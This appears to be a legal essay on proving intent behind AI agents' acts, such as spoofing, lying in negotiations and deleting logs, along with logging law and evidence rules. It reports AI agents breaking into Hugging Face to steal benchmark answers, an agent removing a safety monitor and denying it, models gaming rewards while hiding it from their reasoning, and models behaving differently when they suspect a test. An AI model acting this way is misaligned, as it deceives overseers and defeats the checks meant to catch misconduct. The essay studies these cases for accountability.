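A program cannot be sued or punished, so even if a court found, on good evidence, that a program intended a harmful result, the finding would matter only through its effect on people and companies.

Treating a program as having its own intent could matter most in civil fraud. The English wrong of deceit requires that a person make a false statement of fact, know it is false, and intend the victim to act on it, and that the victim does so and suffers a loss. Suppose a hotel's purchasing agent tells a lamp supplier that a competitor has offered the same lamps for $15, when its records contain no such offer, and the supplier cuts its price. If the agent is only a tool, the hotel has made a false statement, but nobody there knew about it. The supplier might be able to cancel the contract or claim for carelessness, but not for fraud.

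If the court could treat the agent's statement as a knowing lie told to lower the price, the hotel would be in the same position as if a human buyer it employed had lied. The law generally holds a principal liable for misrepresentations that an agent makes with apparent authority, and in some countries fraud can also lead to punitive damages. This seems fair, because the lie benefits the hotel and harms the supplier whether a person or software tells it.

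Functional intent could also settle some questions in agency law. An employer's liability for an employee's wrongs depends on whose purposes the employee was trying to serve. To apply that rule to programs, courts would need to know what a program was trying to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face appear to have been working on the task OpenAI had given them, so the rule would make OpenAI liable for the break-in. Intent alignment, as alignment researchers use the term, concerns a different question, which is whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants.

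In criminal law, a finding that a program acted with intent could serve only as evidence about a human being. Ashton suggests that an agreed definition of intent would make it harder for an owner to deny knowing what a program was trying to do. Gervais and Nay add that as evidence of agents' persistence and deception accumulates, companies that release such agents into sensitive settings will find it harder to deny knowing the risk. They also argue that failing to run available stress tests could support a finding of wilful blindness. That goes further than *Global-Tech*, which does not cover a company that never suspected a problem.

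The owner of the corn-trading program would not be guilty of spoofing merely because an expert showed that the program intended to cancel its decoys. He had asked it to make a profit and may never have looked at its orders. But if he read the expert's report and then left the program running to keep making $1,000 a round, he would know that it placed each decoy in order to cancel it, and a jury could reasonably conclude that he had adopted its plan.

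## Goals and instructions: legal intent compared with intent in AI alignment

Anyone who deploys a software agent has to give it a goal, usually in a written prompt, and may also train it with rewards. The goal is good evidence of the result the deployer wanted, because they wrote it before the agent acted and to get something done rather than to persuade a court. How much it shows about the means they intended depends on how much they left to the agent.

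The effect of a goal on an agent does not reliably show what the goal's author meant. In pricing experiments, an ordinary phrase about not undermining profitability led language models to keep prices high. A court therefore has to work out what the author understood when writing the goal, including what they knew about the market and how they expected the agent to carry it out.

### Four instructions to one trading agent

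Suppose the owner of a small firm uses a learning system to trade corn futures. In every version of the story the agent spoofs. It places large sell orders as decoys, buys five contracts when the price drops, and cancels the decoys. Only the instruction differs:

1. "Push the price down with large sell orders, buy five contracts, and cancel the large orders before anyone accepts them."
2. "Buy five contracts at least four cents below the current price within one second. Do this 200 times a day."
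3. "Maximise profit."
4. "Maximise profit, but never place an order you plan to cancel." Every week, however, the owner retrains the agent on its most profitable trades, which are the ones with decoys.

An owner who tells a trading system to place decoy orders and then cancel them has described spoofing step by step. A court could find that the owner acted with purpose, the highest level of fault, much as the jury did after hearing that Michael Coscia had asked his programmer for a decoy. Using a learning system to carry out the instructions makes no difference, because the owner left it nothing important to decide.

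The target of four cents does not specify an unlawful method. But corn seldom falls that far in a second, let alone 200 times a day, so suppose the owner knew that only decoys could meet the target. The law treats a necessary step towards a goal as intended, even if the person would rather have avoided it. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption. Likewise, an owner who knew that his target required decoys intended the decoys and their cancellation.

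This inference fails if he didn't know. He might have believed that a fast enough program could predict sudden drops in the price. An experienced trader would have trouble convincing a jury that he believed this, but a newcomer might be telling the truth. If he suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it, his wilful blindness would still not amount to an intent to cancel.

Spoofing is a crime because of the method used, so it matters whether the person instructing the agent knows the method. If he demands cheap corn without knowing what the agent must do to get it, he has not chosen to commit a crime.

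The instruction "Maximise profit" does not by itself prove that an agent's owner is at fault, even if the agent spoofs thousands of times, because any business may want profit. A finding against him has to rest on other facts. He was negligent if a reasonable firm would have tested the agent or limited its orders and he did neither. He was reckless if he knew that profit-seeking agents can learn to spoof, as David Byrd's did, and ran this one unsupervised anyway. Neither negligence nor recklessness is enough to convict him of spoofing, though the CFTC could use its rule against reckless manipulation. Adding "whatever it takes" to the instruction would strengthen the case against him, because it suggests that he had thought about improper methods and did not mind them.

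The owner who forbids decoys and then trains the agent on them is the hardest to judge, because he rewards what he prohibited. The judgment depends on whether he read the trading records. If he saw that the best trades used decoys and kept training on them, a court could find that he intended the spoofing, since he chose it every week as his source of profit. The written ban would then count against him as proof that he knew what spoofing was and that he should not do it.

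If he never looked at the records, the ban is some evidence of good faith, and intent cannot be established. But he knew enough about the danger to forbid the conduct, and then set up a training process that favoured breaking the rule. That supports negligence, and recklessness if he realised what the training might do.

Companies have long managed people this way. Wells Fargo set sales targets that many branch employees could not meet honestly, and over more than a decade they opened millions of accounts under false pretences. The bank fired thousands of them for what its own staff called "gaming". In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The only executive prosecutors charged pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, not to fraud. Human employees can testify about the pressure they were under, but a court judging the corn trader would have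 to reconstruct that pressure from training data.

### Intent alignment and specification gaming

Alignment researchers also use the word "intent", but for a different purpose. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano called an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

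Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, rather than by its knowledge or performance. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples for H, believing that H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. It would still be aligned if it misunderstood an instruction or failed to see that an action has a bad side effect. Knowing more would improve its work without making it more aligned.

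*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a harder problem than Christiano's, in which an agent must both understand its user's intentions and "robustly achieve" them. The difference is like that between an attempt and a completed crime. Christiano's version is closer to legal intent, because the law can find that someone intended a result even if they failed to bring it about.

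Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the literal wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

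The break-in at Hugging Face followed the same pattern. Submitting stolen solutions could satisfy a scoring rule without showing whether the models could solve the exercises.

Specification gaming can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public guidance for its models, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted all the files. If the assistant misunderstood the request, it was incompetent but aligned by Christiano's definition. If it knew that the user wanted to keep the files and deleted them because that was quicker, it was misaligned. The user loses the same files in both cases, just as a murder and an accident can both result in a death.

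### How the two notions differ

Legal intent belongs to a person and concerns a particular act. Intent alignment is a match between what a system is trying to do and what its operator wants, whether or not what the operator wants is lawful. Software that helps a fraudster exactly as he wishes is perfectly aligned with him, while software that refused to help would be less aligned with him but do less harm.

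The two notions also treat foreseen side effects differently. In criminal law, indifference to a practically certain harm is no defence to a charge of causing it knowingly. Under Christiano's definition, a side effect matters only if the operator would mind it. If an agent foresees that a trade will hurt a farmer, and its owner does not care about farmers, the agent can make the trade and still be aligned.

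A legal prohibition applies to a person whether or not anyone has repeated it to them. A human employee understands that an order to make money does not include permission to commit crimes. An aligned agent should also infer limits that nobody stated, because it aims to do what its operator wants, not merely what the operator typed. Christiano expects such an agent to decide when to ask its operator by weighing how important the decision is, how confident the agent is, and how annoying the question would be.

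Current models do not reliably infer obvious prohibitions that their instructions leave out. AISI's researchers found, for example, that Mythos 5 needed an explicit ban to stop its simulated attack. An owner who knows this and omits an obvious prohibition is taking a risk, even though the law would not require the owner to state it to an employee.

Criminal courts and alignment researchers need different evidence of intent. A court has to decide what one person had in mind on one occasion, which it cannot rerun. Alignment researchers want to know how a system tends to behave, so they test it many times under varied conditions. A low rate of misbehaviour in those tests does not show that an agent behaved well on the occasion a court is examining, and a single bad trade is weak evidence of the agent's general aims.

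Ashton points out that investigators can open a program and read its estimate of how likely a result was, if it made one, which they cannot do with a human defendant. He adds that a program might come to underestimate the chance of a harmful result, and its actions would then fall outside a definition of intent that depends on foresight.

Neither field has a precise definition of its central term. In *R v Moloney*, Lord Bridge advised judges not to elaborate on what intent means and to rely on the jury's good sense. Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what it means for a machine to have a motive, and the meaning of "what H wants" is even less clear. He also warned against equating a system's motive with the objective used to train it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people do not try to have as many children as possible.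 This gap between motive and training objective is a problem for frameworks such as Operational Agency, which use the training reward as evidence of what a program is pursuing.

### What an agent's conduct proves about its user

If an agent reliably does what its user wants, its acts are good evidence of the user's wishes. A prosecutor who could show that the corn-trading agent was aligned with its owner could use its decoy orders as evidence of the owner's plan, almost as if he had placed them himself. An aligned agent can still make mistakes, such as buying apples for someone who prefers oranges, but weeks of profitable spoofing would be hard to explain as a mistake of that kind.

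The same reliability makes the agent useful to criminals. Coscia's programmer testified against him, but a spoofer with such an agent needs no human helper who might refuse, ask questions or go to the police.

A misaligned agent's actions may not reflect its owner's goal. If an agent spoofs after its owner told it to maximise profit, he may have wanted profit by any means, in which case the agent did what he wanted, or only lawful profit, in which case it was gaming its specification. The orders on the exchange are the same in both cases. To infer the owner's intent from the agent's actions, a court has to know whether the agent was aligned with him, and it cannot know that without first knowing what he wanted.

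Evidence from outside the case can break this circle. Suppose an expert clearly instructs copies of the agent to trade only by lawful means, and they spoof in one run out of 1,000. An owner whose agent had spoofed every day for ten weeks could not then plausibly claim that it was disobeying a similar instruction. If the copies spoofed in half the runs, his claim would be much stronger.

Defendants will be tempted to blame misalignment, partly because the excuse will sometimes be true. But an owner who says that his agents often ignore their instructions can expect to be asked when he found out. If he knew before the trades, he has come close to admitting recklessness.

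### The proposal for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that in high-stakes settings, above all government, the law should require AI agents to be designed to be loyal to their principals only within legal limits. They call agents without such limits "AI henchmen". A law-following agent would refuse unlawful orders and would also refuse to use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones.

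Legal duties now apply to human beings, but the proposal would place duties directly on software, covering core parts of constitutional and criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that an agent would have duties without the full rights of a legal person.

Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which works for speed limits but not for a rule about reasonable care. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, and that future agents could look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They want agents' own legal duties to supplement the liability of principals. Such duties are most needed in government, because immunity often protects the state and its officials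 from lawsuits.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain that intent alignment is not enough because some principals are malicious and others don't care whom they hurt. One remedy is value alignment, which gives agents moral limits that their principals cannot override. The law has some advantages over morality as a source of those limits. Legislatures enact it democratically, it comes from a small number of recognised texts, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. The proceedings also mention that it would be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous command, as happened to the owner who only asked for profit.

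A law-following agent would make the evidence in the corn example much clearer. It would refuse to place the decoys and report that it could not lawfully meet the four-cent target. An owner who still wanted to spoof would have to disable the agent's limits or find another agent, and either step would be stronger evidence of his intent than any goal he had written. People sometimes disable safeguards for legitimate reasons, as OpenAI and AISI did to test their models, but a trader would have no such explanation.

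The most serious objection is that developers may be unable to build such agents. Hernandez Delgado argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that they can embed legal compliance durably. Test results from Anthropic's newer models partly support her doubts, since these models behaved better than Mythos 5 but were also more likely to suspect they were being tested. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give agents power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. This condition is sensible but hard to meet if a model behaves differently when it recognises the check.

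The workshop's participants raised other objections. Automatic compliance comes close to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. Agents might apply seldom-enforced rules more strictly than the legislature expected. An agent could also break discrimination law if, having learned from its training that men commit more violent crime, it refused a man's request but granted the same request from a woman. Some participants thought ordinary liability would give private companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted it, because insurers will pay many of the claims and insurance does not seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much.

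Someone would also have to decide how an agent should interpret a statute. If it follows only the words, it may find loopholes that no legislator thought of, which is a form of specification gaming. If it follows the statute's purpose, it has to decide what that purpose is, which gives it much of the discretion that the proposal was meant to avoid. Laws about intent are especially difficult because the agent would need a working definition of its own intent. For example, it can comply with the ban on spoofing only if it can tell whether it plans to cancel an order.

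The case for law-following agents is strongest where the user's wishes and the public's diverge, and where nobody can effectively sue or prosecute the user afterwards. A commenter on O'Keefe's early forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, argued that an AI system that follows human preferences will obey any law that is obviously a good idea. That would be true if agents served everyone's preferences at once, but an agent that works for one trader serves that trader, and spoofing is illegal because it benefits the trader at other people's expense.

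### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

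A model can be faithful to human intent without obeying every instruction from its user. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This makes it harder to infer a user's wishes from an agent's conduct, because the agent may have been following the developer's instructions. If the developer of the corn-trading agent had banned spoofing, the absence of spoofing would show little about what the owner wanted.

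The Spec is meant to avoid two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little help in situations its users did not foresee. But a model substitutes its own judgement for a user's if it "privately decides" what they really want, a phrase from a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, a model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

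Several of the Spec's rules would keep an agent's acts tied to its instructions. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that a model infers from context can never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. An agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if a supplier's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz reports that models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. An agent that followed these rules could not infer from "Maximise profit" that its owner secretly wanted decoys.

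Users also cannot authorise everything. The Spec's highest-level rules, which neither users nor developers can override, now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. This gives OpenAI's models something in common with law-following agents. Another of those rules requires a model to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. The rule addresses reasoning that AISI's researchers observed in GPT-6 Astra, which often concluded that what it saw was fabricated. In legal terms, an agent that believes its target is imaginary does not intend to harm a real person. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action are just as real. He also regrets that users can now override the separate principle on controlling side effects.

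The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. A week before revising the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The developers' own models served as judges.

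A published rule is therefore evidence of what a developer wanted. But a court would have to compare it with what the developer's training rewarded, as with the owner who banned decoys but trained on them. OpenAI's earlier training had rewarded some cheating, but on present evidence the company looks more like an owner who did not check the records than one who read them and continued.

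## Records: what an agent must log for its purpose to be proved

The owner who banned decoys but trained his trading agent on them was either a spoofer or careless, depending on whether he had read the trading records. A court can determine this only if a record shows what he opened and when. Ordinary software logs seldom include this information because engineers design them to diagnose crashes. They list errors and messages, but not who chose the goal or who saw a warning.

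### What each legal method needs to know

A log that is enough for one legal method can be useless for another. The table lists what a court must establish under each method and what a log would have to contain to help establish it.

| Method | What the court has to find out | What the log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the user | Who used the agent, and for what task | The account that started it, the instructions, the spending or access limits, and who could change them |
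| Imputation through agency | Which employee knew a fact, and whether it concerned their job | Who opened each report, when, and what their role was |
| Mistake in contract | What the programmer and the person running the program knew before the contract | Dated versions of the code or training settings, with the author of each change and the reason for it |
| Inference from design | Why the agent placed or cancelled each order | The condition that triggered each action or, for a learning system, its inputs and model version |
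| Inference of an agreement | Whether competitors pooled data or knew of a common plan | The source of each item of data, whether it was confidential, and what the vendor said about other customers |
| Negligence and recklessness | Which risks the company knew about, and what it did | Test results and warnings, with the name of whoever answered them and the answer |
| The program's own intent | What the agent would have done if one fact had been different | Everything needed to run the agent again from just before the act |

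The date of a record matters as much as its contents. In the Singapore dispute, only what Maxime Boonen knew before the trades could count against B2C2, and the judge had to rely largely on his testimony to learn why he had lowered his fallback price. A one-line note written with the change that day would have been better evidence for whichever side it favoured.

Article 6 of the UNCITRAL Model Law protects contracts whose terms depend on continuously changing information, such as a market price. The log needs a separate entry for the source of that information and the figure the agent received, because the source will show a different figure by the time of a lawsuit.

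A record that a system sent a warning is of limited use without a record of the response. Knight Capital's system sent staff 97 emails on the morning of its faulty trades, but an email in an inbox does not prove that anyone understood it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about human oversight. Companies tend to produce an organisational chart, but they need a named reviewer with the authority to act, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

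*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* extends this criticism to logging in general. It argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, whereas many serious failures come from confusion between people and systems about who had delegated what and who was checking. This fairly describes what went wrong inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Logging duties and their dates

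The EU's AI Act has the broadest logging rules, but they do not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

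Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

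These duties were to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

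Financial rules are older and stricter about time. The main retention periods are these:

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they keep | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | High-frequency trading firms | Every order, including cancellations | Five years | January 2018 |
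| US securities rule 17a-4 | Brokers and dealers | Order records and business messages | Three years (six for trade ledgers) | Already in force |
| US futures regulation 1.31 | Firms and traders with record-keeping duties | Most required records | Five years | Already in force |

Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed to prove intent. Michael Coscia's ten weeks of spoofing ended in the autumn of 2011, and prosecutors charged him three years later. If the AI Act's six-month minimum had been the only rule, he could lawfully have deleted his logs by the summer of 2012. The Act's list of high-risk uses also omits ordinary trading and purchasing, so it would not cover the agent that ordered 1,000 lamps. It would cover screening tools like Workday's if employers used them in Europe.

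The trading rules have a different gap, because they require better records of what a program did than of why it did it. European rules partly fill this gap by requiring a firm to record each material change to its trading software, including who made it, who approved it and when. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that American futures traders keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Traders objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020.

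### An agent's written reasoning

A language model usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, and investigators can read it. For example, the log of one of OpenAI's agents contains the words "This is arguably unauthorized". An English judge once told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he intended, and an agent's notes seem to be the kind of direct evidence that courts have always lacked. The notes are useful only if they reflect what actually influenced the agent, and several experiments have measured how often they do.

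In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. When the hint presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access to a system, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

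Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where flawed scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

Richard Young repeated the hint test on twelve openly available models in *Lie to Me* (2026), with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The worst model acknowledged the hint in about 40 per cent of cases and the best in about 90 per cent. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 54 per cent when the hint was a user's suggested answer. Words acknowledging the hint appeared in roughly 87 per cent of the private reasoning but only 29 per cent of the final answers. A company that keeps its agent's final messages and not the reasoning therefore discards the better evidence. It may be unable to keep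 the full reasoning, because some developers give customers only a summary.

Given these figures, the absence of an admission in the log is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a court thinks it equally likely that an agent did or did not rely on stolen data. If similar agents mention such reliance in only 25 per cent of the cases where it occurs, and never mention it falsely, finding no mention in the log lowers the probability of reliance from 50 per cent to about 43. An admission is much stronger evidence, but it can also mislead, since a model may write about breaking in because it is treating the situation as a simulation.

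The hint experiments probably understate how informative a long log is. A model can pick answer C because of a hint without writing anything down, but it cannot easily plan a break-in over hundreds of steps without making notes. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied how models cheat on programming tasks the same year. In one comparison, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent.

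An agent's reasoning is therefore better evidence of its plan than of its motive. A log may reliably show that an agent meant to cancel an order, because the agent had to keep track of the order to cancel it. The same log may omit that training had taught the agent that decoy orders are profitable. Explanations the agent gives afterwards, when asked, deserve less weight. In AISI's reruns, for example, Mythos 5's answers to separate questions about the attack were a poor guide to what it did.

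Neither kind of statement proves what the owner knew. If nobody read the notes, they are evidence about the agent and about what its owner could have learned by reading them.

### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

An investigator who doubts an agent's stated reasons can apply the counterfactual definition of intent by rerunning the agent with one fact changed. One rerun is enough for a deterministic program, but a learning system needs many.

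The hotel's purchasing agent told a lamp supplier about a competitor's $15 offer that did not exist. Suppose an expert restarts the agent 100 times from the moment before it wrote to the supplier, and it invents the offer in 62 runs. When she changes only the supplier's price, to $15, it invents the offer in 3 of 100 runs. If the agent had misread its records, it should have made the mistake about equally often at either price. The difference suggests that it lied to bring the price down.

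The same method can test the agent's written reasoning. The expert can delete or reverse a sentence in the agent's notes and see whether its next action changes, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents. If the action stays the same whatever the notes contain, the notes are poor evidence of why the agent acted.

To do any of this, the expert needs a record of the exact version of the model, all its instructions, its memory, every message and file it had received, and the settings that control how random its output is. The expert could not do it from a list of the lamps the agent ordered.

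Even a complete log may not be enough if the model no longer exists. Developers regularly retire models, and some change a model without changing its name. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numerical values that make up a model) of every model it had publicly released, for as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights makes a replay possible in principle, but an opponent in a lawsuit would still need access to them. An agent that keeps learning is harder to preserve. The owner who retrained his corn trader every week would have to keep a copy for each week.

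The world around the agent also changes. Replaying the spoofing would require a simulated market, and the expert would have to guess how other traders would have responded to orders they never saw. The agent may notice that the market is artificial and behave differently, as some models may have done in AISI's reruns. If the conduct is rare, even 50 reruns can easily miss it.

Even a clear replay result leaves some doubt, because an agent that lies in 62 of 100 runs might have made an honest mistake in the disputed incident. Replay evidence is strongest when it agrees with the original log and both sides' experts can reproduce it.

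### Getting the records before a jury

The hearsay rule would not exclude most of an agent's log. The rule generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it asserts is true, but American federal rules define a statement as something a person says or writes. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit allowed prosecutors to use a Google Earth image with a marker showing where border agents had arrested a man. The court reasoned that the program had generated the marker's position and that a program's assertion is not hearsay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, also expects the hearsay rule not to apply to AI output, because the rule exists to make cross-examination possible and nobody can cross-examine a program.

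The instructions in the log can raise hearsay issues because a person wrote them. Prosecutors can use an owner's instructions against him under the rule on statements by an opposing party. If he wants to rely on his instruction not to use decoys, he can argue that it falls under the hearsay exception for statements showing a person's state of mind at the time.

Whoever offers a log must also show that it is genuine. Rule 901(b)(9) lets them do this with evidence that the system produces accurate results, and rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the system's records in writing instead of testifying. The standard is low, and a certificate can establish that the log came from the hotel's system but not that the agent's account of its own reasons is correct.

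English cases show the danger of trusting such records too easily. Between 1999 and 2015, courts relied on figures from Horizon, an accounting system with serious faults, to convict more than 900 people who ran post office branches. The courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence that they didn't, and the defendants could not get that evidence. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

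In August 2025 the American committee published a first version of proposed rule 707, on reliability, to close what Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* calls a loophole. A human expert must show that her methods are reliable, but a party might avoid that test by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. The committee gave the example of an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. Some critics feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

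The rule is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee redrafted it to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side and, in all but exceptional cases, an expert. It then put off publishing the new draft until it had consulted specialists that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

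Rule 707 would not apply to much of an agent's log, because it covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a witness gave it. The time an agent cancelled an order is an ordinary fact, but an AI system's conclusion that another agent meant to cancel it would be an opinion, and the results of a replay usually would be too. The draft's explanatory note is useful even without the rule, since it tells judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. It also says judges should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, unless validation studies or similar evidence show that the process rarely makes mistakes. If a model's explanations of its actions leave out most of what influenced those actions, the explanations would be hard to admit under that standard.

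Logs are also easy to forge, because they are mostly text. The committee is working on a Rule 901(c) for evidence that one side claims AI has fabricated. The challenger would first have to present some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, expects courts to rely increasingly on a file's history and points out that somebody usually owns that history. The defendant often owns the history of an agent's log.

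### When records can convict their keeper

If a company keeps good records of its agents, prosecutors may use them against it. Coscia's order records and the notes on Navinder Sarao's software both ended up in court. For this reason, a cautious lawyer might advise a client to log as little as the law permits.

Developers, unlike employers, can also train an agent to write more innocent notes. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed its cheating, it learned to omit the cheating from its reasoning but continued to cheat. A log of that reasoning is worse than none because it looks like proof of good faith.

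Regulators deal with missing records most directly by punishing the failure to keep them, whatever they contained. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $125 million because its staff had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not have to show that any message was improper. American law gives companies no privilege against self-incrimination, so they cannot withhold their logs on that ground. An individual trader has the privilege, but it generally does not protect the contents of records he made voluntarily or was legally required to keep.

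Destroying records is riskier than never making them. Under a 2002 federal statute, anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started, can go to prison for up to 20 years. In civil cases, rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge tell jurors to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. The duty to preserve data begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. A company that set its agents to keep no logs, long before any dispute, has usually violated neither the statute nor the rule.

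Both rules depend on intent, so the problem of attributing intent returns if an agent deletes its own log. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor. If the law treats the agent as a tool, no person meant to destroy evidence, and the deletion might carry no penalty. The practical solution is to store the log where the agent cannot change it. American brokers must already keep electronic records in a form that either prevents overwriting or preserves every alteration with its time and author. Extending that rule to other companies' agents would cost little compared with arguing about a deleted log.

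Courts and regulators can also order a company to keep data. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office a similar power over the companies it supervises. The privacy objection is serious, because a log detailed enough to prove an agent's purpose will often record its user's health, finances or love life. But it is a stronger argument for limiting who can read the logs, and for how long, than for not making them.

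The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives developers a stronger incentive to keep logs than the American rule does. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence about a product, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, but a developer who kept no useful logs would have little evidence to do it with.

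Good records can also clear the company that keeps them. Yardi won its California case by showing how its software handled customers' data, and Mukherjee and Chang say that evidence about a system's design can help the defence as well as the other side. A careful company therefore has some reason to keep logs voluntarily, but a company that suspects its agents make money improperly does not, and the presumption against a company with missing logs applies only in civil cases. A criminal court cannot presume that a defendant intended to spoof because his agent's log is missing. If legislators want such a defendant to be prosecuted, they would have to make failing to keep the log a separate offence, with a penalty large enough that he would not prefer it to a conviction for spoofing.
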